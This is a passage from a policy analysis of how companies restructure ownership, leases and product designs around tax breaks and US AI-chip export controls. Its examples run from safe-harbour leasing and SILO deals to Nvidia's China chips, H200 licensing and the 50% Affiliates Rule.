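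A share of that size could arise even if nobody switched, because the market is shrinking. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), written with Wood Mackenzie, forecasts a 23% fall in home solar in 2026. Suppose companies owned 51 of every 100 systems installed in 2025 and households owned the other 49. If companies install 51 again and the whole decline comes from households that give up on solar, companies would own 51 of 77 systems, or 66%. This estimate is rough because the forecast measures capacity, not the number of systems. The rush in late 2025 also probably pulled the full-year share below 51%, so switching could still explain some of the increase. Separating the two effects would take a model of the whole market, like the one Allcott and his co-authors built for cars.

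The difficulty of switching to leases probably explains part of the slow response. Car dealers already offered leases from established finance companies, whereas many solar installers had sold only for cash or with a loan. SEIA reports that these installers have struggled to make the change. They also face longer sales cycles and a shortage of tax equity, which is money from investors who want tax benefits that a project's developer cannot use.

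Prepaid leases may reduce the difficulty. The household pays its rent in advance and gets the value of the credit as an immediate price cut, and the solar company handles repairs for an initial period. Such a lease is close to a purchase, like the car leases that customers bought out soon after signing. Ohm Analytics projected that prepaid deals would make up about 10% of the market by the end of 2026, but companies offer them only in some states.

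### Selling a tax benefit through a lease

With cars and solar panels, the law denied the user a credit that an owner could claim. Ownership also matters when the user qualifies for a tax benefit but owes too little tax to use it. A business can deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable income over several years. These deductions, called depreciation, normally go to the owner, along with any investment credit. An airline with no profits gets nothing from these tax benefits that year. If a profitable company owned the aircraft instead, it could use the benefits at once and charge the airline a lower rent in return.

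Before 1981, the IRS gave advance approval to such a deal only if the lessor took on some of an owner's risks. The lessor had to keep at least 20% of the price at risk and expect a profit even without the tax benefits. The user could not have a right to buy the equipment for less than its market value. The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 created a "safe harbour", a list of formal conditions that guaranteed treatment as a lease. The lessor now had to keep only 10% of the price at risk, and the user could keep legal title under state law and buy the equipment back for $1.

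The Senate Finance Committee's *Safe Harbor Leasing* (1981) includes a hypothetical deal that the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation prepared for a hearing. Company X buys a machine for $1 million but never expects to owe tax. It sells the machine on paper to company Y, which pays tax at 46%. Y pays $200,000 in cash and owes X the other $800,000, plus 15% interest, in 15 annual payments of $136,800. X leases the machine back for the same $136,800 a year, so the rent and the loan payments cancel out, and the $200,000 is the only significant sum that changes hands. X uses the machine throughout and buys it back for $1 at the end.

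| Period | What drives Y's tax | Change in Y's tax |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | $100,000 investment credit and first depreciation | −$169,000 |
| Years 1 to 4 | Depreciation and interest exceed rent | −$352,000 |
| Years 5 to 15 | Depreciation has ended and rent exceeds interest | +$329,000 |
| Simple total | | −$192,000 |
| Value at signing | Later amounts discounted at 8.1% a year | −$321,000 |

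Most of the gain comes from timing. Y saves tax early and repays some of it as much as 15 years later, when a dollar is worth much less to it. The 8.1% discount rate is the 15% interest rate after tax.

Y has therefore paid $200,000 for tax savings worth $321,000, and X has in effect bought a $1 million machine for $800,000. The government gave up $321,000 in tax to give X a $200,000 benefit, or 62 cents on the dollar.

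John Chapoton, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, told the committee that users would do much better, because buyers would compete until users received nearly the whole benefit. In his example, a new company sells the early tax savings on a $100,000 machine for $29,000 and keeps rent deductions worth another $16,000. The total, $45,000, is what an established company would get from the same investment. But the new company gets the $16,000 only if it later earns enough profit to use the deductions, and company X never does. Neither example shows how much of the benefit reached users in practice, since the companies had not disclosed how they split the gains.

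Companies leased more than $37 billion of property through about 51,000 safe-harbour leases in 1981 and 1982, according to Riley's analysis of IRS returns, *Safe Harbor Leasing, 1981 and 1982*. Sale-and-leaseback deals like the one between X and Y made up 21% of the leases but 89% of the value. Lawyers, accountants and brokers received $267 million, only about 0.7% of the value of the property. The main cost fell on the treasury, as predicted in Section 1 for very cheap switching. The Joint Committee expected the leases to reduce revenue by $27 billion over five years.

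Many users were in the struggling industries that Congress had wanted to help, such as airlines, railways and carmakers. But some highly profitable companies that had already eliminated their tax bills sold their surplus credits, and some corporate groups leased equipment between their own subsidiaries. In September 1982 Congress cut back the benefits, generally for leases signed after 1 July, and set the scheme to expire at the end of 1983. Monthly filings fell from 5,123 in June to 954 in December.

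A fall that steep suggests that companies had signed most of these leases for the tax benefits, although some had probably brought deals forward to beat the new rules. It does not show how much equipment they would have bought anyway. Chapoton claimed that much of the spending would not have happened without the leases, but Riley counted leases rather than extra investment. The car study found that most of the extra leases had replaced purchases, so a large number of leases is not good evidence for Chapoton's claim.

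### Subway cars and the courts

Cities and transit authorities owe no income tax, so they cannot use depreciation deductions themselves. In 1984 Congress limited the value of selling those deductions to investors by requiring investors who leased property to tax-exempt bodies to spread the depreciation evenly over at least 125% of the lease term.

That limit did not apply to the lease-in/lease-out deal, because the investor deducted rent instead of depreciation. *Tax Implications of SILOs, QTEs, and Other Leasing Transactions with Tax-Exempt Entities* (Shvedov, 2004) gives a simplified example. A US company rents a property from a foreign city for 34 years and immediately rents it back to the city for 20. The company pays $89 million of its rent in advance and deducts about $15 million a year for six years, while the city's rent comes in slowly. The city sets aside most of the $89 million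 to cover its own payments and keeps the rest as a fee.

New rules in 1999 treated such advance rent as a loan, and these deals stopped, according to the IRS. Investors moved to the sale-in/lease-out, in which they bought the property and deducted depreciation. In 2002 New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority sold subway cars worth $1.18 billion to two companies and leased them back for 30 years. The authority gained $104 million. The arrangers collected $23 million, almost 2% of the property's value, which was well above the average for safe-harbour leases. One reason may be that safe-harbour leases did not have to reflect economic reality, whereas the later deals had to resemble real leases closely enough to survive an audit.

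In October 2004 Congress acted again, capping an investor's deductions from a lease to a tax-exempt body at the income from that lease, with exceptions. It expected the cap to raise $26.6 billion over ten years. In 2005 the government officially labelled sale-in/lease-out (SILO) deals abusive, and the *Treasury Press Release on Abusive "SILO" Arrangements* warned that the IRS would challenge the benefits investors had claimed.

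A central question in the court cases that followed was whether the investor had ever taken on an owner's risks. The contracts usually gave the tax-exempt party an option to buy the property back, not a duty, because a duty would have shown that it had remained the real owner. In January 2013 a federal appeals court disallowed the New York utility Con Edison's deductions even though the other party had only an option, because that party was reasonably likely to use it, according to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. United States*.

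The Tax Adviser (2013) noted that only $328,066 of tax was at stake. But the ruling overturned the only lower-court victory a taxpayer had won in these cases, according to Spector's *Con Ed Reversal Ends LILO/SILO Saga* (2013). Spector also warned that it cast doubt on fixed-price purchase options in conventional leases, so stopping the shelters also hurt honest lessors. The Tax Court later used the same test against the energy company Exelon and also upheld penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Power Down Like-Kind Exchanges and SILOs Do Not Mix in Exelon* (2018).

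### Data centres in Virginia and Texas

Many data-centre tax breaks instead waive sales tax on equipment. A loss-making company gains as much from such a waiver as a profitable one, so it doesn't need to find another owner who can use the benefit. Who qualifies can still depend on how the deal is structured. Virginia and Texas have two of the largest exemptions.

| | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|
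| Who can benefit | Operators and their tenants | Owners, operators and occupants that register with the state |
| Buildings with several tenants | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
| Leased servers | Exempt | Taxable if the lease is for one year or less |
| Tax waived | State and local | State only, at 6.25% |
| Revenue cost, fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | Just over $1 billion |

In Virginia, the operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development authority that sets minimum levels of investment and job creation. The sales and use tax exemption covers equipment that operators or tenants buy or lease, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The authority may publish the jobs and investment of an operator and its participating tenants, which suggests, but does not prove, that it counts them together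 towards the minimum.

The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief tax official, applies the investment and job requirements to the data centre as a whole, so a landlord's building and a tenant's servers probably count towards the same minimum. The Comptroller's definitions do not require the operator to own the equipment, so servers owned by a leasing company do not disqualify a site. But several small tenants cannot pool their spending, because the rules allow only one occupant. A 2023 bill would have admitted shared sites, according to a fiscal note from the Texas Legislature, but the Comptroller's guidance still excludes them.

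The one-occupant rule treats two similar services differently. Ten companies that each put their own servers in a shared building would all pay the state tax. If one cloud provider filled the same building with servers and sold computing time to those ten companies, the building could qualify for the tax break, since the customers would not be occupying space. This gives customers a reason to prefer cloud rental, but they have other reasons to rent, and no good estimate exists of how many choose it because of the tax.

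Under the rule on short leases, in FindLaw's copy of the statute, the state tax disappears once a lease runs longer than a year. Suppose a company rents servers for a qualifying site at $10 million a month. A 12-month lease costs $120 million plus $7.5 million in state tax. A 13-month lease costs $130 million with no state tax, so the extra month adds only $2.5 million to the total. A cluster of leases just over a year long would show that companies respond to the rule, but checking for one would require data on individual leases.

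The Texas Comptroller's register of approved sites, *Data Centers in Texas*, lists a company called 1102 McKinzie LLC as the owner, occupant and operator of a data centre with the same name. A developer might set up such a company to satisfy the one-occupant rule. But developers often put each building in its own company to limit their liability, so the register doesn't show which reason applies here.

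Audits have found broken promises rather than changes of form. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office had audited only 20 of 138 approved Texas sites by July 2026 and found six in breach. At least four had not created the required jobs, one was too small, and one reported that its power agreement had fallen through.

Both exemptions have cost far more than lawmakers expected. When Texas enacted its exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015, official analyses projected "no significant fiscal impact", according to *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026). EnergyCapitalHTX reported that the exemption cost just over $1 billion in fiscal 2025, against an earlier estimate of $130 million. In April 2026 the Comptroller's office estimated that the state would lose $3.2 billion over the next two years, according to The Texas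 Tribune (2026), which called this a likely underestimate. Virginia lawmakers renewing their state's exemption in 2016 expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group that wants to limit it. The boom in data-centre construction can explain overruns like these without any restructuring.

As with the car credits, value for money depends on how much investment would have happened anyway. Virginia's report assumes, based on a 2019 review by the legislature's audit commission, that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. On that assumption, the exemption leaves the state and its localities $1.25 billion better off from 2024 to 2029.

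By the report's own figures, Virginia's gain depends heavily on that 90%. With the exemption, Virginia collects an estimated $5.35 billion from the industry and gives up $3.23 billion, a net gain of $2.11 billion. If all the investment had come without the exemption, Virginia would have collected both sums, or $8.58 billion. It therefore breaks even if about 25% of the investment would have come anyway, and loses money if the share is higher. The state did not check the companies' figures, and the model appears to count some existing jobs in two overlapping periods, so the break-even share may be lower.

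Virginia kept its exemption in 2026, and it runs until 2035, with extensions to 2040 and 2050 for operators that meet higher investment and job targets, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending the exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Warner and Thornton expect it to be a major target in the 2027 legislative session, including for existing projects.

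### Who gets the deductions on AI servers

Under the federal income tax, an AI developer with heavy losses may get little immediate value from depreciation deductions on its servers. It could instead rent them from a profitable company or a leasing vehicle, a company that investors set up to own the chips and collect rent. If the lease is genuine, the owner deducts the cost of the servers and pays tax on the rent, while the developer deducts the rent when it has profits to offset.

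The advantage depends on how fast the owner can deduct the cost. Suppose the servers cost $100 million, the tax rate is 20% and the discount rate is 8%. If the owner deducts the whole cost at the end of the first year, it saves $20 million in tax, worth $18.5 million today. If it deducts the cost evenly over five years, it saves $4 million a year, worth $16 million today in total. The faster schedule is worth about $2.5 million more to the owner, who may pass some of that on through lower rent. A developer that owned the servers but had no taxable income would save no tax in the first year.

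By comparison, the Texas sales-tax exemption would save $6.25 million on the same servers immediately, whether or not the buyer ever made a profit. The income-tax advantage is smaller partly because servers wear out or become obsolete quickly. The tax shelters of the 1990s and 2000s were valuable largely because they delayed tax for decades. Computers could already qualify for five-year depreciation even when a tax-exempt body leased them, according to Shvedov, but investors wanted assets that would last more than 20 years. Hospital scanners with a five-year life were too short-lived to interest them, and most AI chips would be too.

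AI developers may therefore lease servers for tax reasons, but a lease is weak evidence of this. Developers also rent to save cash and to avoid owning chips that lose their value. A better test would be whether loss-making developers lease more than profitable ones with similar access to finance, and whether the gap widens when Congress speeds up tax depreciation.

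## Limits on chip performance and shipment size

US export controls on AI chips have depended mainly on how powerful each chip is, whereas tax breaks on servers depend mostly on who owns the equipment. A rule issued in January 2025 would also have counted how many chips a customer bought. A chipmaker needs a licence to sell a chip just above the performance limit in China, but can sell a slightly weaker chip without one. For years, BIS refused these licences by default.

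Nvidia, the largest US exporter of AI chips to China, has good reason to redesign its products around such a limit. Its revenue from China and Hong Kong was more than $17 billion in fiscal 2025, about 13% of its total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025). It can also spread the cost of a redesign over many units.

### Redesigns and new limits

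In October 2022 the US government restricted chip exports to China using limits on computing power and on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China to fall just under those limits. Interconnect speed matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Reducing it doesn't slow each chip's own calculations, so a designer can lower interconnect speed and keep much of the chip's value to customers.

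BIS changed the test a year later, in October 2023. One aim was to stop companies selling chips engineered to fall just below the first limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The new test used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres.

Density matters because a limit on TPP alone would encourage companies to sell more, smaller chips. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre chip has a TPP of 8,000 and therefore a density of 10. Its maker could divide the design into four 200-square-millimetre chips, each with a TPP of 2,000. Each small chip would be far below a TPP limit of, say, 4,000, but its density would still be 10. To lower the density, the maker has to use more silicon for the same performance, which adds to the cost of every chip it sells.

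The new rule covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20 to replace it. The H100, Nvidia's unrestricted design from the same generation, is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The National Law Review (2026) lists the H100's TPP as 15,832, so the higher ratio implies a TPP of about 2,370 for the H20, 85% below the H100's.

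In April 2025, 18 months after the second set of limits, the government began to require a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). About three months later the government let sales resume. By then Nvidia was reportedly preparing another compliant chip, the RTX 6000D, which uses a cheaper type of memory.

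| Date | Change in US policy | Nvidia chip for China | Months until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on computing power and interconnect speed | A800, H800 | 12 |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and performance density | H20, TPP about 2,370 | 18 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | RTX 6000D, memory bandwidth about 1,100 GB/s | 3 |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 | 6 |
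| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences below a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | H200, TPP 15,832 | |

There are too few AI chip models for the statistical test that Sallee and Slemrod ran on cars, but the test is hardly needed because Nvidia openly announces chips designed to comply with the limits. In July 2025, it described a new chip for China as fully compliant, Reuters reported in *Nvidia nimmt Verkauf von Grafikprozessorchips nach Peking wieder auf*.

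### Compliance or avoidance?

Whether such a redesign counts as avoidance depends on the purpose of the limit. If BIS set it at the level below which a chip poses little risk, a company that designs to the limit is complying as intended, like a carmaker that improves fuel economy to lower the tax. If the limit is instead a proxy for something else, such as the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers, a chip just below it does almost as much harm as one just above it. The 2023 changes suggest that BIS took this second view of the A800 and H800. Their sale was still lawful, and it was predictable because a published limit gives designers a target.

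The H20 is harder to classify. Losing 85% of its TPP made it much less useful, especially for training. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and inference, which means running a trained model, often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July 2025 that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in memory. He also cited reports that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s, probably with a cluster powerful enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. Those rules restrict supercomputers separately, so a cluster can exceed the supercomputer limit even if each of its chips is below the chip limit.

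Nvidia says the controls have helped its competitors. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said they had cut its share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. A spokesperson called the controls "outdated" and said they covered gaming products released almost five years earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a broader argument that more US sales would make Chinese companies more reliant on American suppliers. Opponents reply that the sales would fill a gap in China's own chip supply.

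Events in 2026 support the opponents on two points. First, when Washington allowed sales of the far more powerful H200, Beijing held most of them back, so US controls are only one reason for Nvidia's lost market share. Second, Chinese demand for weaker Nvidia chips was very high, which suggests that domestic suppliers had not filled the gap. Nvidia's argument may still hold in the long run, because Chinese chipmakers learn from each generation they sell. Neither side can easily show how fast those chipmakers would have improved without the controls.

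Moolenaar wanted a limit that stays slightly ahead of the best chip China can produce in large numbers and rises as China improves, rather than a new ban on the H20. A chip designed to fall just below that limit would be little better than what Chinese buyers could get at home, so redesigning chips to comply would no longer defeat the rule's purpose. Chipmakers would find it harder to plan, though, because the limit would depend on changing estimates of Chinese production.

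A moving limit on each chip's performance would also leave the number of chips uncontrolled. By Moolenaar's own estimate, Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2025. A few million imported chips of similar quality would multiply China's supply of computing power.

In October 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each. Nvidia designed the card for professional workstations, but the companies mainly wanted it for inference. Total orders from China exceeded 6 million. One source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards worldwide in 2027, so factory capacity limited these sales more than the export rules did.

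### Orders small enough to need no licence

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control quantity as well as performance. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and set an allocation for many countries. BIS would normally have refused further licences once exports to a country exceeded its allocation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. An exception allowed exports of small amounts of computing power to any country not under a US arms embargo.

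The exception covered up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year. That equals 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" in the White House's description. Because the limit applied to total computing power, it allowed fewer chips as they became faster. A customer could have bought 747 of Nvidia's newer B200s (about 36,000 TPP each) or 498 B300s (about 54,000 each).

An exemption like this gives large buyers a reason to split their orders. A company that wanted 17,000 H100s would have needed a licence, but ten companies that each wanted 1,700 would not. Setting up or recruiting the extra buyers costs very little compared with the chips. Embargoed countries could not use the exemption directly, so the worry was that buyers elsewhere would collect small shipments and send them on to those countries.

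Counting chips per customer per year prevents a buyer from avoiding the limit simply by splitting an order, since a hundred orders of 17 chips use up the same allowance as one order of 1,700. Purchases split among several sellers are harder to catch because each seller knows only its own sales, so either the customer has to add them up in a signed declaration or BIS has to do so in a register. Catching purchases split among related buyers is harder still, since it requires a rule that treats companies under common ownership as one customer. If the limit applies per calendar year, a customer could also take 1,700 chips in late December and another 1,700 in early January.

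Most of the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so exporters never tested its limits. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. The replacement has a threshold of 12 million TPP, measured by the computing power that linked data centres provide to companies based in China and other embargoed countries rather than by the chips in an order.

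### Case-by-case licences for the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

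AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, 0.4% below the maximum, and the rule lists it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify. BIS evidently chose a maximum that would admit these two existing chips. Its earlier limits had instead led Nvidia to design chips that met them.

BIS also applied some lessons from past redesigns to its wording on memory. Memory bandwidth, which TPP and density never covered, now has its own limit. BIS requires exporters to count every connection between the processor and its memory chips as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot avoid the memory limit by moving some memory and leaving its bandwidth out of both totals.

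The volume condition caps total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what US customers have received of the same product since it first went on sale. If US customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. A chip made only for China would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero. That removes the incentive to design a special chip for this licensing route, although weaker chips that need no licence are unaffected. Because the allowance is based on all past US sales, it stays large for an older chip even after US demand falls.

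Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. Moolenaar expected this to limit approvals because memory chips were scarce, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). It is less clear whether BIS can enforce the condition. Nvidia restarted H200 production for Chinese orders in March 2026, and an outsider can hardly tell what those factories would otherwise have made.

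An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there, hold no stake in any party to the deal and be free of control by companies from China or other embargoed countries. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. The exporter must also explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch. These are strong checks against a mislabelled or secretly improved chip, but few people doubted what an H200 could do, and there is more uncertainty about who will use it.

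BIS relies mostly on declarations about who will use the chips and for what. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military use and describes how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent based in, one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer needs permission to give undisclosed users the weights of a model trained on the chips, which are the numbers that make up the model. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer through an exporter that wants the sale.

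Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau get the case-by-case review. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if an identical chip ships from another country or goes to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Sending the chips through the United States makes the laboratory test possible. It probably also makes the government's 25% easier to collect, since the rule coincided with a 25% tariff on such chips, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes.

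Critics objected to selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China at all. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

### Approved chips and delivered chips

In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in its first deliveries in August, but most of each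 company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to export 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. If all those approvals met the 50% condition, US customers must have received at least 1.76 million H200 and MI325X chips.

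Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, according to figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Commerce Department evidently did not treat being on the list as proof of military use. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which had added significant security requirements.

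Other reports raise doubts about how strictly officials applied the conditions. Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia sought comments on the proposed licence conditions from Alibaba and ByteDance, and that its top lawyer relayed them to US agencies, according to a committee summary of his testimony. It is unclear whether officials changed the conditions in response. The Commerce Department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. That practice is reasonable, but here the comments came from the companies that the conditions were meant to constrain. Khaleej Times also reports that a Chinese university with close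 military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales to China in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong that month while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

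Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, $2.4 billion in sales would amount to only 120,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources may have overstated it. Either way, Beijing's import policy seems to have kept more H200s out of mainland China in 2026 than the US conditions did.

The published BIS licences limited a buyer to 75,000 H200s, equal to about 44 years of the abandoned low-volume allowance. This limit apparently did not cover everything a corporate group could buy. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia had approval to ship 75,000 chips to Tencent, while AMD had approval to ship a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. ByteDance and one of its subsidiaries had the same arrangement.

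## Subsidiaries, parent companies and intermediaries

The licences for Tencent and its subsidiary apparently treated them as separate buyers. How a rule treats a subsidiary matters even more when the parent company could not get the chips itself, so US export rules have used two tests that consider who owns the buyer. In 2025 and 2026, exporters were unsure whether one test still applied, and the US government suspended the other as part of a trade truce with China.

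### Three ways to classify a buyer

A rule can classify a company by where it is incorporated, by where its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) is headquartered, or by how much of it restricted parties own. The ownership test needs a list of restricted parties, such as BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that can receive certain US-controlled goods only under licence.

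Suppose a data-centre operator incorporated in Malaysia wants to buy AI chips. A Singapore holding company owns all of it. A Shanghai technology group that is on no US list owns 60% of the holding company, a Beijing investment firm on the Entity List owns 30%, and the managers own 10%. The table shows how each test would treat the operator, and how the results would change if the 60% stake had a different owner.

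| Test | Shanghai group keeps its 60% | Singapore company buys the 60% | Singapore company then sells a 20% stake to a second listed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Licence needed | No licence | Probably no licence |
| Listed parties own at least 50% | No licence (30%) | No licence (30%) | Licence needed (50%) |

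The operator is the same Malaysian company throughout, with the same building and perhaps the same customers. The incorporation test never covers it. The headquarters test covers it only while the Shanghai group is at the top of the ownership chain, and the ownership test covers it only once the two listed firms together hold half.

The headquarters test is broader in that it covers every Chinese-owned group, including those the US government has no particular reason to distrust. It is also less exact. BIS's 2026 guidance on the test does not define "ultimate parent", so it is unclear how the test applies in the last column, where no owner has a majority. The ownership test is precise, but its coverage changes abruptly at 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the US version also covers companies further down the chain. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns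 half of company B, the rule covers B even though the listed firm's indirect share is only 25%. If the listed firm owned 49% of A, and no other listed party had a stake, the rule would cover neither company, even if A owned all of B.

Control through board seats or management rights does not count towards the 50% ownership threshold. A listed firm could therefore sell one percentage point of a subsidiary, keep most of its influence, and free the subsidiary and every company below it from the restrictions. A cluster of stakes just under 50% would be a sign of this, but private companies in many countries do not publish their shareholdings. AI safety laws that count affiliates' revenue towards a threshold also have to define how much ownership or control makes a company an affiliate.

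### The requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries

BIS adopted the headquarters test in the same set of rules that stopped sales of Nvidia's H800. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applied worldwide, so it covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

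In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the existing requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations, alongside the rule's new worldwide licence requirement. In May, BIS said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the older one still applied.

BIS had only issued a press release. It had not repealed the Diffusion Rule or changed any requirement from before 2025, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect,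 because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

BIS answered the exporters on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries still applied. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had left the requirement in place. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covers products that contain the chips.

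On that reading, anyone who sold chips to a Chinese-owned subsidiary without a licence after May 2025 broke the rules, even if they thought the requirement had lapsed. Whether a sale was avoidance or a violation depended on how one read a press release. BIS said that "bona fide" data-centre operators that already had the chips need not stop using, storing or servicing them "until further notice", but it did not define "bona fide". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* takes this to include data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence. BIS gave sellers no such assurance. Its guidance refers them to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

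Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned subsidiaries bought during that year. The figure in circulation comes from one source, who told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). The article uses the figure for chips in its headline but for servers in its text. An AI server commonly holds eight chips, so the figure would mean about eight times as many chips if it refers to servers. If it refers to chips, it could approach the 880,000 that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

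Tom's Hardware also suggests that purchases by these subsidiaries could explain a 366% jump in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia. They may explain some of it, but US cloud companies were also building data centres there, and trade totals do not show who owns the importer. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, called the gap "a HUGE problem". He also worried about orders placed directly with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC must make extra checks on such orders, and he said the guidance left it unclear whether BIS was enforcing this requirement.

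### The Affiliates Rule

The May 2026 guidance applies to advanced chips and depends on where the parent company is based, whereas the Affiliates Rule, or 50% Rule, applies to US-controlled goods generally and depends on whether a company's owners are on a list. Before BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company usually did not apply to a legally distinct subsidiary unless BIS had also listed the subsidiary by name. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a subsidiary, although BIS told exporters to watch for signs that the goods would reach the parent.

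Under the new rule, restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The relevant lists are the Entity List, a list of military end users and part of the Treasury's sanctions list. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally apply. BIS modelled the 50% test on one that the Treasury has long used for sanctions. The rule does not cover companies in the United States, even those that a listed party wholly owns.

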